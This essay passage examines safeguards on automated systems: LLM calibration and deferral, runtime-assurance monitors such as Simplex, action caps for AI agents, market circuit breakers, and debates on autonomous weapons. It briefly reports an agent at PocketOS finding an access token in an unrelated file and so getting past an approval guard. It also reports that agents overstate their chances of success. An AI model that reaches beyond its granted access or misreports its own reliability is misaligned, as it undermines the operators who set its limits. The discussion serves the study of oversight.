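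Good calibration does not ensure that a model defers the right cases. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that attaches the same confidence to every answer, equal to its overall accuracy. Such a model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. If it is right 90% of the time, it will defer every case at a confidence threshold of 99% and none at a threshold of 80%.

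*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen language models on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Some questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, could be answered only by someone who had been there. The score was the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time scores 0.1875 on average.

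Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated probabilities were either close to 25% or above 80%. The score depends on knowledge as well as calibration, and one volunteer is weak evidence for comparing models with people. Newer models have since replaced the best ones tested. Still, the scores vary so much that a designer cannot assume a particular model is well calibrated without measuring it.

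Agents seem to do worse at predicting their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. If deferring a task counts as a loss of 30 and failing as a loss of 100, an agent that predicts 77% for every task will attempt them all and fail on 78 in 100, when it should have deferred them all. Asking the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration. Oddly, predictions made before the work began tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) attributes some overconfidence to tools such as web search, which return noisy results that agents treat as solid evidence.

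Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, can make calibration worse, according to several studies cited in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026). But much of the error looks correctable. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 16 to 27 percentage points across four models. A correction fitted to a separate set of questions reduced it to between 0.5 and 3.2 points.

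*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why this is possible. Models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Steering the stated confidence towards the internal signal improved calibration considerably. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that training agents with rewards for predicting how each attempt would end turned a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal, which a designer could use to decide when to call a person.

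These repairs rely on past cases resembling future ones, and strict thresholds need many past cases. A tester needs about 300 answers marked "99%", all correct, to show with 95% confidence that such answers are wrong no more than 1% of the time. Deferral also misses errors that come from false assumptions. When the program at the plant applies the cleaning limit during production, its calculation shows no uncertainty, so it doesn't call anyone.

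### A simple controller that takes over

In May 2016 a student pilot in an American F-16 fighter passed out during a tight turn over Arizona. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor flying nearby shouted over the radio three times for the student to recover. At the third shout, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

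*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce *runtime assurance*, in which a separate mechanism overrides unsafe commands while a machine is operating. The commands can come from a person, as in the F-16, or from a program.

In the best-known version, the *Simplex* architecture, a complex controller such as a neural network runs the machine most of the time, and nobody has to prove the controller safe. A monitor tracks the machine's state. When it is almost too late to prevent harm, the monitor switches control to a much simpler backup, which engineers have verified.

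This works only if the engineers know several things in advance:

- how the machine responds to commands, including the limits of its brakes, engines or valves
- which states count as harm
- a backup controller that can avoid those states
- the *safe set*, meaning the states from which the backup will always succeed.

The safe set is usually the hardest to work out, because failure can become unavoidable before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

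A car approaching a wall at 50 km/h, with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second every second, needs 12 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 1.4 metres between checks, so the backup has to start braking when the wall is about 13.5 metres away. As long as these figures are right, the car will not hit the wall, whatever the neural network does. Because preventing the harms that the safe set covers no longer depends on the network, engineers can replace it without repeating the proof.

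But on a wet road the same brakes might slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second. The car then needs 24 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at roughly 35 km/h even though the monitor and the backup worked as designed. The engineers could assume the road is always wet, but then the backup would take over 24 metres from every wall on dry days too, which is earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that reduces this problem by working out the safe set for the current conditions while the machine runs, and by choosing among several backups. The design kept a mobile robot safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

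Another approach is to simulate the backup from the machine's current state many times a second, and let the complex controller continue only while the simulation ends safely. This avoids calculating the whole safe set in advance, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that predictions become less accurate further into the future. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) also drop the requirement to verify the backup beforehand, because checks at run time can reject its unsafe commands too. They proved the design safe and applied it to groups of F-16s, where it prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

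*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex for machines that contain large AI models, with thresholds set from earlier tests. This is promising for robots and vehicles, where engineers can define harm by distance, speed or pressure. It is much harder to do for an agent that handles e-mail and files, because nobody can write an equation for which messages will lead to harm, and a backup controller can't take back a message once someone has read it.

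### Limits on action

For such agents, designers can limit what an error can do without predicting which errors will occur:

| Limit | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the rate of actions | Damage grows slowly | It keeps growing until somebody notices |
| Cap on total spending | A maximum loss | Many agents reach their caps together, or the cap blocks a payment that is needed |
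| Narrow permissions | Actions outside the list cannot happen | The agent applies a permitted action to the wrong thing |
| Delayed deletion | A period in which people can undo the deletion | Nobody looks before the period ends |
| Staged release | A new version reaches few users at first | Rare faults do not appear in a small group |
| Confirmation enforced outside the model | No action without separate approval | The person approves out of habit |

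A rate limit is easy to confuse with a cap on the total. Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds of up to $50, at most 20 times an hour. If a fault appears on Friday evening and nobody notices for 60 hours, the shop can lose $60,000. A total cap of $2,000 limits the loss to that amount, even if nobody notices for a month. But a company running 500 agents with the same fault, each with its own $2,000 cap, could still lose $1 million, so it also needs a cap on the account they share.

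Staged release usually catches common faults but often misses rare ones. If a company gives a new version to 1% of its users, who together make 10,000 requests a day, a fault that affects one request in 1,000 will appear about ten times on the first day. A fault that affects one in a million has only a 1% chance of appearing that day, but will appear about once a day after full release.

An instruction such as "ask before deleting anything" is weaker than any of these limits because it relies on a model that sometimes misreads its inputs. If the model overlooks the instruction once in 1,000 times, an agent that makes 10,000 deletions will make about ten without asking. A server that refuses every deletion until a person enters a code does not depend on the model. But the code has to be out of the agent's reach, since the agent at PocketOS found its access token in an unrelated file. The person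 also has to read the request, and many of Yan's participants approved deletions nobody had asked for.

### Brakes on the stock market

American share trading has three layers of automatic limits. One is the *market-access rule*, in force since 2011, which requires brokers to check every order before it reaches an exchange and block any that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or whose price or size looks like a mistake. Knight Capital was subject to the rule in 2012, but its account limit was not connected to the router, so it could not block the router's orders.

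*Price bands* prohibit trades in an individual share at prices too far above or below its recent average. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. The SEC approved the bands in May 2012 to replace the single-stock halts it had introduced after the flash crash, as its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* explains.

Market-wide *circuit breakers* halt activity when a measured quantity passes a set limit. The exchanges created them after the Dow Jones index fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchange officials wrote with advisers from trading and investment firms, covers their history.

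The first circuit-breaker rule halted trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points, which was then about 12%. As the index rises, a fall of the same number of points is a smaller percentage loss. The breaker first tripped on 27 October 1997, after a fall of 350 points, or only 4.5%. The market had fallen by at least that percentage on 11 earlier days since 1945. When trading resumed, the index dropped another 200 points and a second breaker closed the market for the day. SEC staff concluded that the thresholds were far too low.

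In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the first threshold at 10%. That was too high to halt trading in the flash crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes. Under the current rule, in force since April 2013, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 index halts all share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% halts it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The 7% and 13% halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

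The 7% breaker tripped four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Exchanges halted more than 9,000 shares and funds on time. The futures exchange had no automatic link to the breaker, so its staff manually halted trading after hearing on a conference call that the breaker had tripped. That took about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts.

The working group concluded that the halts calmed the market and did no harm. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) also found that prices stabilised and selling pressure eased after trading resumed. Both groups represent exchanges that run the breakers, and neither could observe the same days without halts. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious signs of disorder as prices neared the threshold and said the market would probably have been fine without halts (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock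 market circuit breakers*). The evidence that the breaker worked as designed is therefore stronger than the evidence that investors needed it.

### The morning of 24 August 2015

On 24 August 2015, one safeguard failed to trigger and others triggered far too often. Worries about the world economy had driven prices down before the New York market opened at 9:30. The most heavily traded fund tracking the S&P 500 was already down more than 5%, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015).

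By 9:35 the fund was down 7.8%, which suggests that the market-wide breaker should have tripped. But the official index fell only 5.2% at its lowest. According to SEC staff findings reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the index used prices from each share's main exchange, and the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies by 9:35. The breaker's threshold and connection were sound, but the index it relied on was still using Friday's closing prices for the rest.

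Meanwhile, the price bands produced 1,278 trading pauses. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that people can trade like shares. Those products averaged more than three pauses each, while 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

Daniel Gray of the SEC described part of the cause at the *Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016). After each pause, an auction set a new price. The exchange that handled most of these funds limited how far that price could move, so the auctions left many orders unfilled. Those orders then went straight into ordinary trading, moved the price sharply and set off another pause. More than half the pauses were repeats. More than half also came while prices were recovering, so a rule meant to stop wild prices was delaying the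 recovery.

The pauses also made it harder to value the funds. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They cannot do this when the fund or many of the shares it holds are not trading. Stacey Cunningham of the New York Stock Exchange told the hearing that many firms' own limits, set under the market-access rule, also took them out of the market briefly when sellers most needed buyers.

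Gray warned against explanations that would apply to every fund, since most had no trouble, and noted that funds that normally traded little for their size were more vulnerable. Three sets of limits, each sensible by itself, interacted in a way that their designers had not tested under stress, though these safeguards did not start the fall.

The exchange later widened its auction limits and began to extend pauses automatically when many orders remained unfilled. In 2021 the working group recommended that a separate organisation also calculate the S&P 500, as a backup for the breaker. A second calculation protects against a computer failure, but it would not have helped in 2015 if both organisations had used the same out-of-date prices.

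### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after its share prices fell by almost half in the summer of 2015. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% threshold at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading had resumed. On 7 January it hit the 5% threshold at 9:42 a.m. and the 7% threshold at 9:58, so the market was open for only about 13 minutes that day. Regulators suspended the breaker from 8 January, by which time share prices had fallen more than 10% in four trading days.

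Many people blamed the *magnet effect*. Investors who fear that a halt will stop them from selling later have a reason to sell now. If enough of them do, their sales push the price to the threshold and trigger the halt.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, looked for this effect in second-by-second futures prices. Sudden price jumps became more frequent as the index approached a threshold, but a further fall became no more likely and ordinary volatility did not rise. They found no such pattern in a period without breakers. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market wide circuit breakers in China*, also concluded that the halts failed to steady the market. But *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the two thresholds. All three studies depend on two days of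 halts, which provide little evidence for separating the effect of the rule from that of nervous traders.

American data are more plentiful but also disputed. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues built a model in which prices become more volatile as a halt gets closer, and found the same pattern in E-mini futures between 2013 and 2020 (*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, 2024). The working group found no magnet effect in March 2020, partly because the index fell past 7% after the halts and settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. This test was rather weak, because investors could have rushed to sell before the halt even if prices fell further afterwards.

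Chen advises setting wider thresholds where prices normally move more, and looking for direct signs of disorder as well as a falling price. China's first threshold was tighter than the American one, although its market was more volatile. The two-point gap between China's thresholds also gave investors still holding shares at the first halt a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed.

An electrical breaker has no magnet effect, because the current does not change in anticipation of the breaker tripping. The risk arises when the people or programs being limited can take the threshold into account and lose something by being stopped.

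### Circuit breakers for armies

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, by an American army officer and two academics, proposes military circuit breakers to prevent the kind of flash war that Scharre fears. Governments would agree on an "escalation metric" based on factors such as the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon. A treaty would require a breaker in every AI weapon and every AI system that advises commanders. If the metric rose too quickly, all of them would pause or reduce their attacks, while surveillance continued so that commanders could see what was happening. Soldiers would know the threshold, however, and could lose a great deal by stopping.

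The three writers recognise the main difficulty, which is that nobody controls both armies. They also accept that an aggressor might win ground while staying just below the threshold, and that defenders might lose some engagements by pausing. They would allow defenders a proportionate response and consider the remaining losses better than a wider war. They cite the international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent.

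That precedent is weaker than it looks, because inspectors can examine a chemical plant, but a government could remove a breaker from its drones' software overnight. Two sides with different sensors would also measure escalation differently, so one might pause several minutes before the other. A commander who saw the metric nearing the threshold might attack at once to act before the pause, as investors sell before a trading halt.

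Trust determines whether pausing makes sense. Suppose a navy expects to lose four ships if it keeps fighting, none if both sides pause, and ten if it pauses alone. Pausing loses fewer ships on average only if the navy is more than 60% sure that the other side will pause too. A treaty could raise that confidence, but confidence is likely to be low in a crisis.

A navy can stop an exchange of fire from growing by limiting its own replies, even if the enemy does not agree to a limit. In the earlier case of the two drone fleets, every shot drew two in reply, so the fighting doubled each round. If one fleet still fired two shots for each one it received, but the other fired only one for every four, the exchange would halve every two rounds and die out. The restrained fleet would receive about four times as many shots as it fired, which few commanders would accept if the shots were sinking ships.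 Commanders might accept this when only warning shots or unmanned drones are involved, because the losses would be small compared with those of a war.

### When stopping is dangerous

A breaker is appropriate only when stopping is a *safe default*, the state chosen to do least harm when a system is uncertain or broken. Stopping is a safe default for a lift or a refund program, but not for a ventilator keeping a patient alive or a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

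An aeroplane needs air moving over its wings to stay up, so it cannot stop to wait for instructions. Hobbs and colleagues explain that a car or a helicopter can stop as its backup, whereas a fixed-wing aircraft can fly in a circle known to be clear, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Such defaults may not last. An aircraft can circle only until its fuel runs low, so somebody still has to decide what happens next.

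The right default also depends on why the system failed. Suppose the program at the chemical plant crashes for an hour. Runaway reactions happen once every fifty years, so leaving the valve shut for that hour costs about $230 on average. Opening it loses a $200,000 batch, so it should stay shut. But if the cause is a power cut that also stops the cooling pumps, the chance of a runaway reaction might be one in 100. Leaving the valve shut could then burst the vessel, at an average cost of $1 million, so it should open.

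### Safeguards as components

Every monitor, cap and breaker can itself be wrong. Suppose a complex controller makes ten dangerous errors a year and a monitor catches 99% of them, missing 0.1 a year. The monitor also takes over needlessly once a month, and one in 100 of these takeovers causes an accident, which adds 0.12 accidents a year. The total of 0.22 a year is still far better than the ten without a monitor.

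If engineers improve the controller until it makes only one dangerous error in ten years, the same monitor does more harm than good, because it prevents nearly 0.1 accidents a year but still causes 0.12. Engineers should then reduce its false takeovers or remove it. False activations of MCAS, an automatic safeguard on the 737 MAX, brought down two aircraft.

A safeguard also gives less protection if it shares inputs with what it guards. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different types of sensor for this reason. A monitor that reads the same pressure sensor as the plant's program will make the same mistake when someone flushes a pipe.

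Faults in a safeguard can stay hidden for years because it rarely has to act. The American market-wide circuit breaker tripped once between 1988 and the start of 2020, and its 20% threshold has never tripped. In 2019, while preparing the first test of how to reopen after a 20% fall, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for the next morning. They also found that one of the systems that publish share prices would have rejected the closing prices they sent it.

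## Whether some decisions should be kept from machines

Anyone who wants to keep a decision from machines has to show that a person would do better, or give a reason to prefer the person even if the machine makes fewer mistakes. Some people conclude that machines should not make certain decisions at all, since supervisors can be too slow and automatic limits can fail. Machine error alone does not establish this, because people err too, and an operator in charge of the valve at the chemical plant would respond too late to save the vessel.

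### Weizenbaum's objection

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In a 1976 book he argued that nobody should give computers the work of a judge or a psychiatrist, for a reason that does not depend on error rates. He accepted that computers could make such judgements and might sometimes get them right, but Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, quotes him as adding that they would make them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept."

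Weizenbaum's reason for this was that a computer's intelligence, however acquired, is alien to human concerns. He compared computers to people who judge a culture they don't belong to. Unlike a program, a judge who sentences a thief knows what it is like to be tempted or ashamed. Weizenbaum would still object to a program choosing sentences even if it always chose the same ones as a good judge.

His objection would therefore apply even to a machine that never erred, so a machine's safety record, good or bad, is not evidence for or against it. The objection also gives no reason to keep a program from controlling a pressure valve, since the people at the plant don't care whether the program understands the fear of an explosion.

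### Moor's reply

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, thought that Weizenbaum had confused lack of information with lack of competence. A well-informed outsider can decide well. A foreign doctor may treat patients better than anyone in their own community, and a computer may be good at choosing drugs for infections even though it has never had an infection. Moor also found the word "bases" ambiguous. If it means a computer's internal workings, people already trust one another's decisions without knowing how brains produce them. If it means the reasons a computer gives, Moor thought nobody could rule out in advance that these would be excellent, though he did not predict that they would be.

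Moor treats competence as an empirical matter, judged mainly by a record of past decisions and the reasons given for them. The record matters most when answers are clearly right or wrong. Someone who regularly picks winning horses does not have to explain how. When the standard is fuzzy, as in grading essays, nobody can compile a clear record, so the reasons count for more.

His example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics. It applied more than 200 rules and could show a doctor which ones had led to its advice, so the doctor could check the advice without knowing the program's overall record. In an early evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

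Moor was equally critical of people who trust computers without evidence. He wrote that "the computer says so" should not count as a reason to accept a decision unless someone has rigorously tested the computer at that kind of decision. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided to lay off a fifth of the staff, when the computer had only identified who had been there for the shortest time.

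### Three maxims and one reserved decision

Moor thought that once people know how competent a computer is, they should ask whether using it would serve their goals better than using a person. He considered three general prohibitions and rejected all of them.

Moor rejected the rule that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. He saw some sense in it, because a computer that told people which shoe to put on first would make their lives worse, however good its choices. But if a program's diagnoses saved many more lives than doctors' did, the doctors' wish to decide would not outweigh the additional lives saved. He also rejected the rule that computers should never make decisions that people make more competently. Some factory work and long space journeys are so dull or dangerous that it could be right to accept somewhat worse decisions from computers to spare people.

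The remaining maxim, that computers should never make decisions people can't override, seemed the most reasonable to him. But he imagined a case in which computers drove cars with far fewer deaths than human drivers did, and accidents soared whenever people overrode them. He thought there would then be a persuasive moral argument for not allowing overrides.

The example shows that a right to override can lead to more deaths, but it includes only two options. Suppose that computers driving a country's cars would cause ten fatal crashes a year. If passengers could take the wheel, they would prevent three of these and cause 40 others. Forbidding them to drive is clearly better. But if a passenger could only make the car pull over and stop, passengers might prevent two crashes and cause one, which is slightly better than having no override. The company could also keep a switch that stops the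 whole fleet, for faults that no passenger would notice.

Moor thought computers should never make one kind of decision, the choice of our basic goals and values and the priorities among them. People judge every other decision by these goals, and there is no further standard for checking whether a computer has chosen them well. He thought this would restrict computers very little, because people rarely change their basic goals.

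Moor's rule may restrict machines more than he expected, because many ordinary settings contain priorities among values. The program at the plant should dump the batch when the chance of a runaway reaction exceeds 0.2%, which is the $200,000 value of the batch divided by $100 million of damage. That damage figure leaves out deaths. If an explosion would also kill five workers and the owners count each death as a loss of $10 million, the threshold falls to about 0.13%. Whoever chooses the $10 million is setting a priority between money and life. If the program learned the threshold from operators' past behaviour, it would be setting that priority itself, though probably nobody at the plant would describe it that way. Under Moor's rule, the program could apply the threshold, but a person would have to choose it.

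Moor's view of responsibility partly answers Weizenbaum's concern. Moor held that a computer can cause harm but is not morally or legally responsible for it: "One cannot sue a computer." People therefore have to keep asking how anyone has shown that the computer is competent and why it is better than a person for the job. Moor feared that economic pressure would stop them from asking.

Weizenbaum could still reply that a defendant is owed judgement by another human being. Moor could accept this as one of the human values to weigh. They would then disagree about whether enough extra accuracy could ever outweigh it, and testing the computer would not settle that disagreement.

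### Decisions with no track record

Moor's approach works best for decisions that come up often and is hard to apply to rare catastrophes. Suppose a severe nuclear crisis happens once every ten years, and a government wants to know with 95% confidence that a program misjudges fewer than 1% of them. The program would have to judge about 300 crises without an error, which would take about 3,000 years.

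Simulated crises build a record faster than real ones, but they contain only what their designers thought of. Ordinary days provide a long record of false alarms, though not of how the program performs while an enemy is jamming its sensors. Moor allowed for missing records by giving more weight to a computer's reasons and to inspection of its program. An officer with a few minutes can hardly assess the reasons, but inspection can be done beforehand and might reveal a shared chip or a satellite that mistakes sunlight for missiles. Inspection is therefore good for ruling systems out, but a system that passes may still have faults that nobody looked for.

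Nobody has demonstrated such a program's competence, so Moor's own standard implies that it should not get the decision until someone does. For nuclear war, that may never happen. But no president has had to judge a real nuclear attack either, so the standard, applied evenly, also disqualifies the president, even though somebody or something has to decide.

A better reason to keep the decision to retaliate from a machine is that a government may not need the machine's speed. If a country's missile submarines would survive an attack, its government can wait some hours before it retaliates. This reason holds even if programs are better than people at judging alarms. A country whose missiles could all be destroyed in the first ten minutes has a stronger motive to automate, and its best remedy is to make some of its missiles harder to destroy.

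### The record of driverless cars

Unlike nuclear crises, driving offers a long record. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In late 2024, researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with those from human drivers. They expected human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas to produce 78 claims for property damage and 26 for injury. Waymo's cars led to nine and two, reductions of 88% and 92%.

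Liability claims are a good measure here because they depend on who was at fault. If another driver hits a Waymo car from behind, the crash usually doesn't count against Waymo. The human figures came from more than 500,000 claims. Two injury claims is a small number, but chance can hardly explain a gap this large.

But the comparison has weaknesses. Waymo helped carry it out, and both injury claims were still open. The cars drove mainly on city streets in places with mild weather. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the result does not show that the cars are safer than a careful, sober person.

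A distance of 25.3 million miles is too short to measure a death rate. The United States has about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.3 deaths over that distance. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, a company would need about 240 million miles without a death.

### Average error and the worst case

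In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the cars' software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Nobody was hurt. Cars in a fleet share flaws, as weapons of one type do, but Waymo was able to correct the whole fleet with a software update, whereas each human driver has to learn separately.

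An average can hide the danger of a shared mistake. In a hypothetical city, human drivers kill 100 people a year. Their errors are mostly independent, so the total rarely exceeds 130. Driverless cars there would normally kill 20 people a year, but each year there is a 3% chance that a faulty update reaches every car and kills 3,000 people before the company can stop the fleet. That risk adds an average of 90 deaths a year, which brings the driverless cars' average to 110, only slightly worse than that of human drivers.

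The city would probably not learn this from its records. There is a 74% chance that ten years would pass without a faulty update, in which case the cars would appear five times as safe as human drivers. A fair comparison therefore has to include an estimate of disasters that have not happened yet. The accident record does not supply that estimate, so engineers have to look for ways the whole fleet could fail together.

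They can also limit such failures. If the company sends each update to 1% of its cars first and the fault shows up there, a bad update kills about 30 people instead of 3,000. The average falls to about 21 deaths a year, and the cars are then nearly as safe as their record suggests. This doesn't work for a fault that appears only in the first snow of winter, after every car has the update.

For cars, the average harm, including rare disasters, is probably enough to decide whether machines should drive. Losing 3,000 people in one morning would be terrible for a city, but the survivors would still benefit from the safer years. After a large nuclear war, there might be no safer years to offset the loss, so a low average error rate is a much weaker argument for automating a launch.

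### The dispute over autonomous weapons

Governments have argued for more than a decade about keeping some military decisions from machines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* explains that the ICRC would prohibit only those whose effects are unpredictable and those that target people directly. For the rest, it would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use.

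The ban on unpredictable weapons is based on the risk of error, and Moor could accept it. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports draft rules that would require armies to test these weapons in realistic and varied conditions and show that they are reliable enough. The ban on targeting people is also partly based on the risk of error. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would pose no significant risk to civilians, or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. But the ICRC also has an ethical objection to delegating life-and-death decisions, which resembles Weizenbaum's and would apply even to a program that recognised surrender perfectly.

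The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but not after it goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon could identify the bus correctly and still hit civilians because its information was an hour old. A warship's status does not change this way, so an old classification is less likely to be wrong.

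Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2026) jointly called for a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. They warned of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and weaker accountability for violations of the law. The concern about accountability follows from Moor's remark about suing computers, since a court needs a person responsible for the attack.

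The United States made the opposite case in *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for the same UN talks. It argued that autonomous functions can reduce harm to civilians in five ways:

- weapons can destroy or deactivate themselves when they are no longer needed
- AI can search hours of video for signs of civilians
- software can estimate more accurately what a strike would damage
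- weapons that find and track targets can hit them with fewer and smaller warheads
- robots and automatic defences can reduce the need for soldiers to fire at once in self-defence.

Machines can also give people more time to decide, whereas the usual worry is that they leave less. If a robot scouting a building ahead of a patrol comes under fire, the soldiers are not in immediate danger and have time to check who is inside. A system that shoots down incoming rockets gives commanders longer to consider their response.

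However, much of the paper's evidence concerns accuracy and does little to show whether machines choose targets well. People chose the target in its best-known case, the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American missions over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The paper's examples of weapons that do more of the choosing, such as submunitions that search for tanks, are aimed at objects rather than people. The ICRC's proposals would restrict such weapons but not necessarily ban them, so the paper's position is closer to the ICRC's than the phrase "killer robots" suggests.

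The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) cites a Pentagon directive that aims to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could make a weapon hit an unintended target.

The ICRC replies that today's most technologically advanced wars have brought widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians. This is a fair warning against judging weapons by their makers' promises, but it doesn't show how the same wars would have gone with cruder weapons. Both claims can also be true. If a new weapon halves the number of civilians killed per strike and commanders order three times as many strikes because they trust it, civilian deaths rise by half.

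### The votes of 2026

In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, five voted against and nine abstained, according to *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*, an Agence France-Presse report in The Straits Times. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

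The vote took place in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament before the full Assembly votes, according to an ICRC statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The numbers had hardly changed since December 2025, when the full Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Such resolutions are not binding.

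At a review conference in Geneva that November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had to decide whether to open negotiations on binding rules. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The ICRC and campaigners wanted a treaty negotiated within a year, while the United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding document.

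The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press article, reports that the countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. A group of government experts will draft the document and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called the compromise a "watered-down mandate."

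Armies may not wait for the result. Agence France-Presse notes that Russia has reportedly used fully autonomous drones in Ukraine, though the Associated Press found that such weapons were not yet in widespread use. The 163 votes for the resolution show that most governments want rules, but rules might not work because several of the countries most able to build these weapons voted against it or abstained.

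### What the United States and China have agreed

The clearest written statement by the United States and China concerns nuclear weapons. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese account, reproduced in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024), has almost the same sentence. According to a briefing transcript from the American Presidency Project, a US official said the two countries had never made this statement before. It is a political commitment, not a treaty, and neither account provides a way to verify it.

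The written accounts of later meetings match less well. After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the Chinese account affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control," while the American one announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the two and notes that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification. On 19 November, Xi, President Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin approved a joint declaration in Shenzhen. Its full text, in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war must never be fought but does not mention AI or human control.

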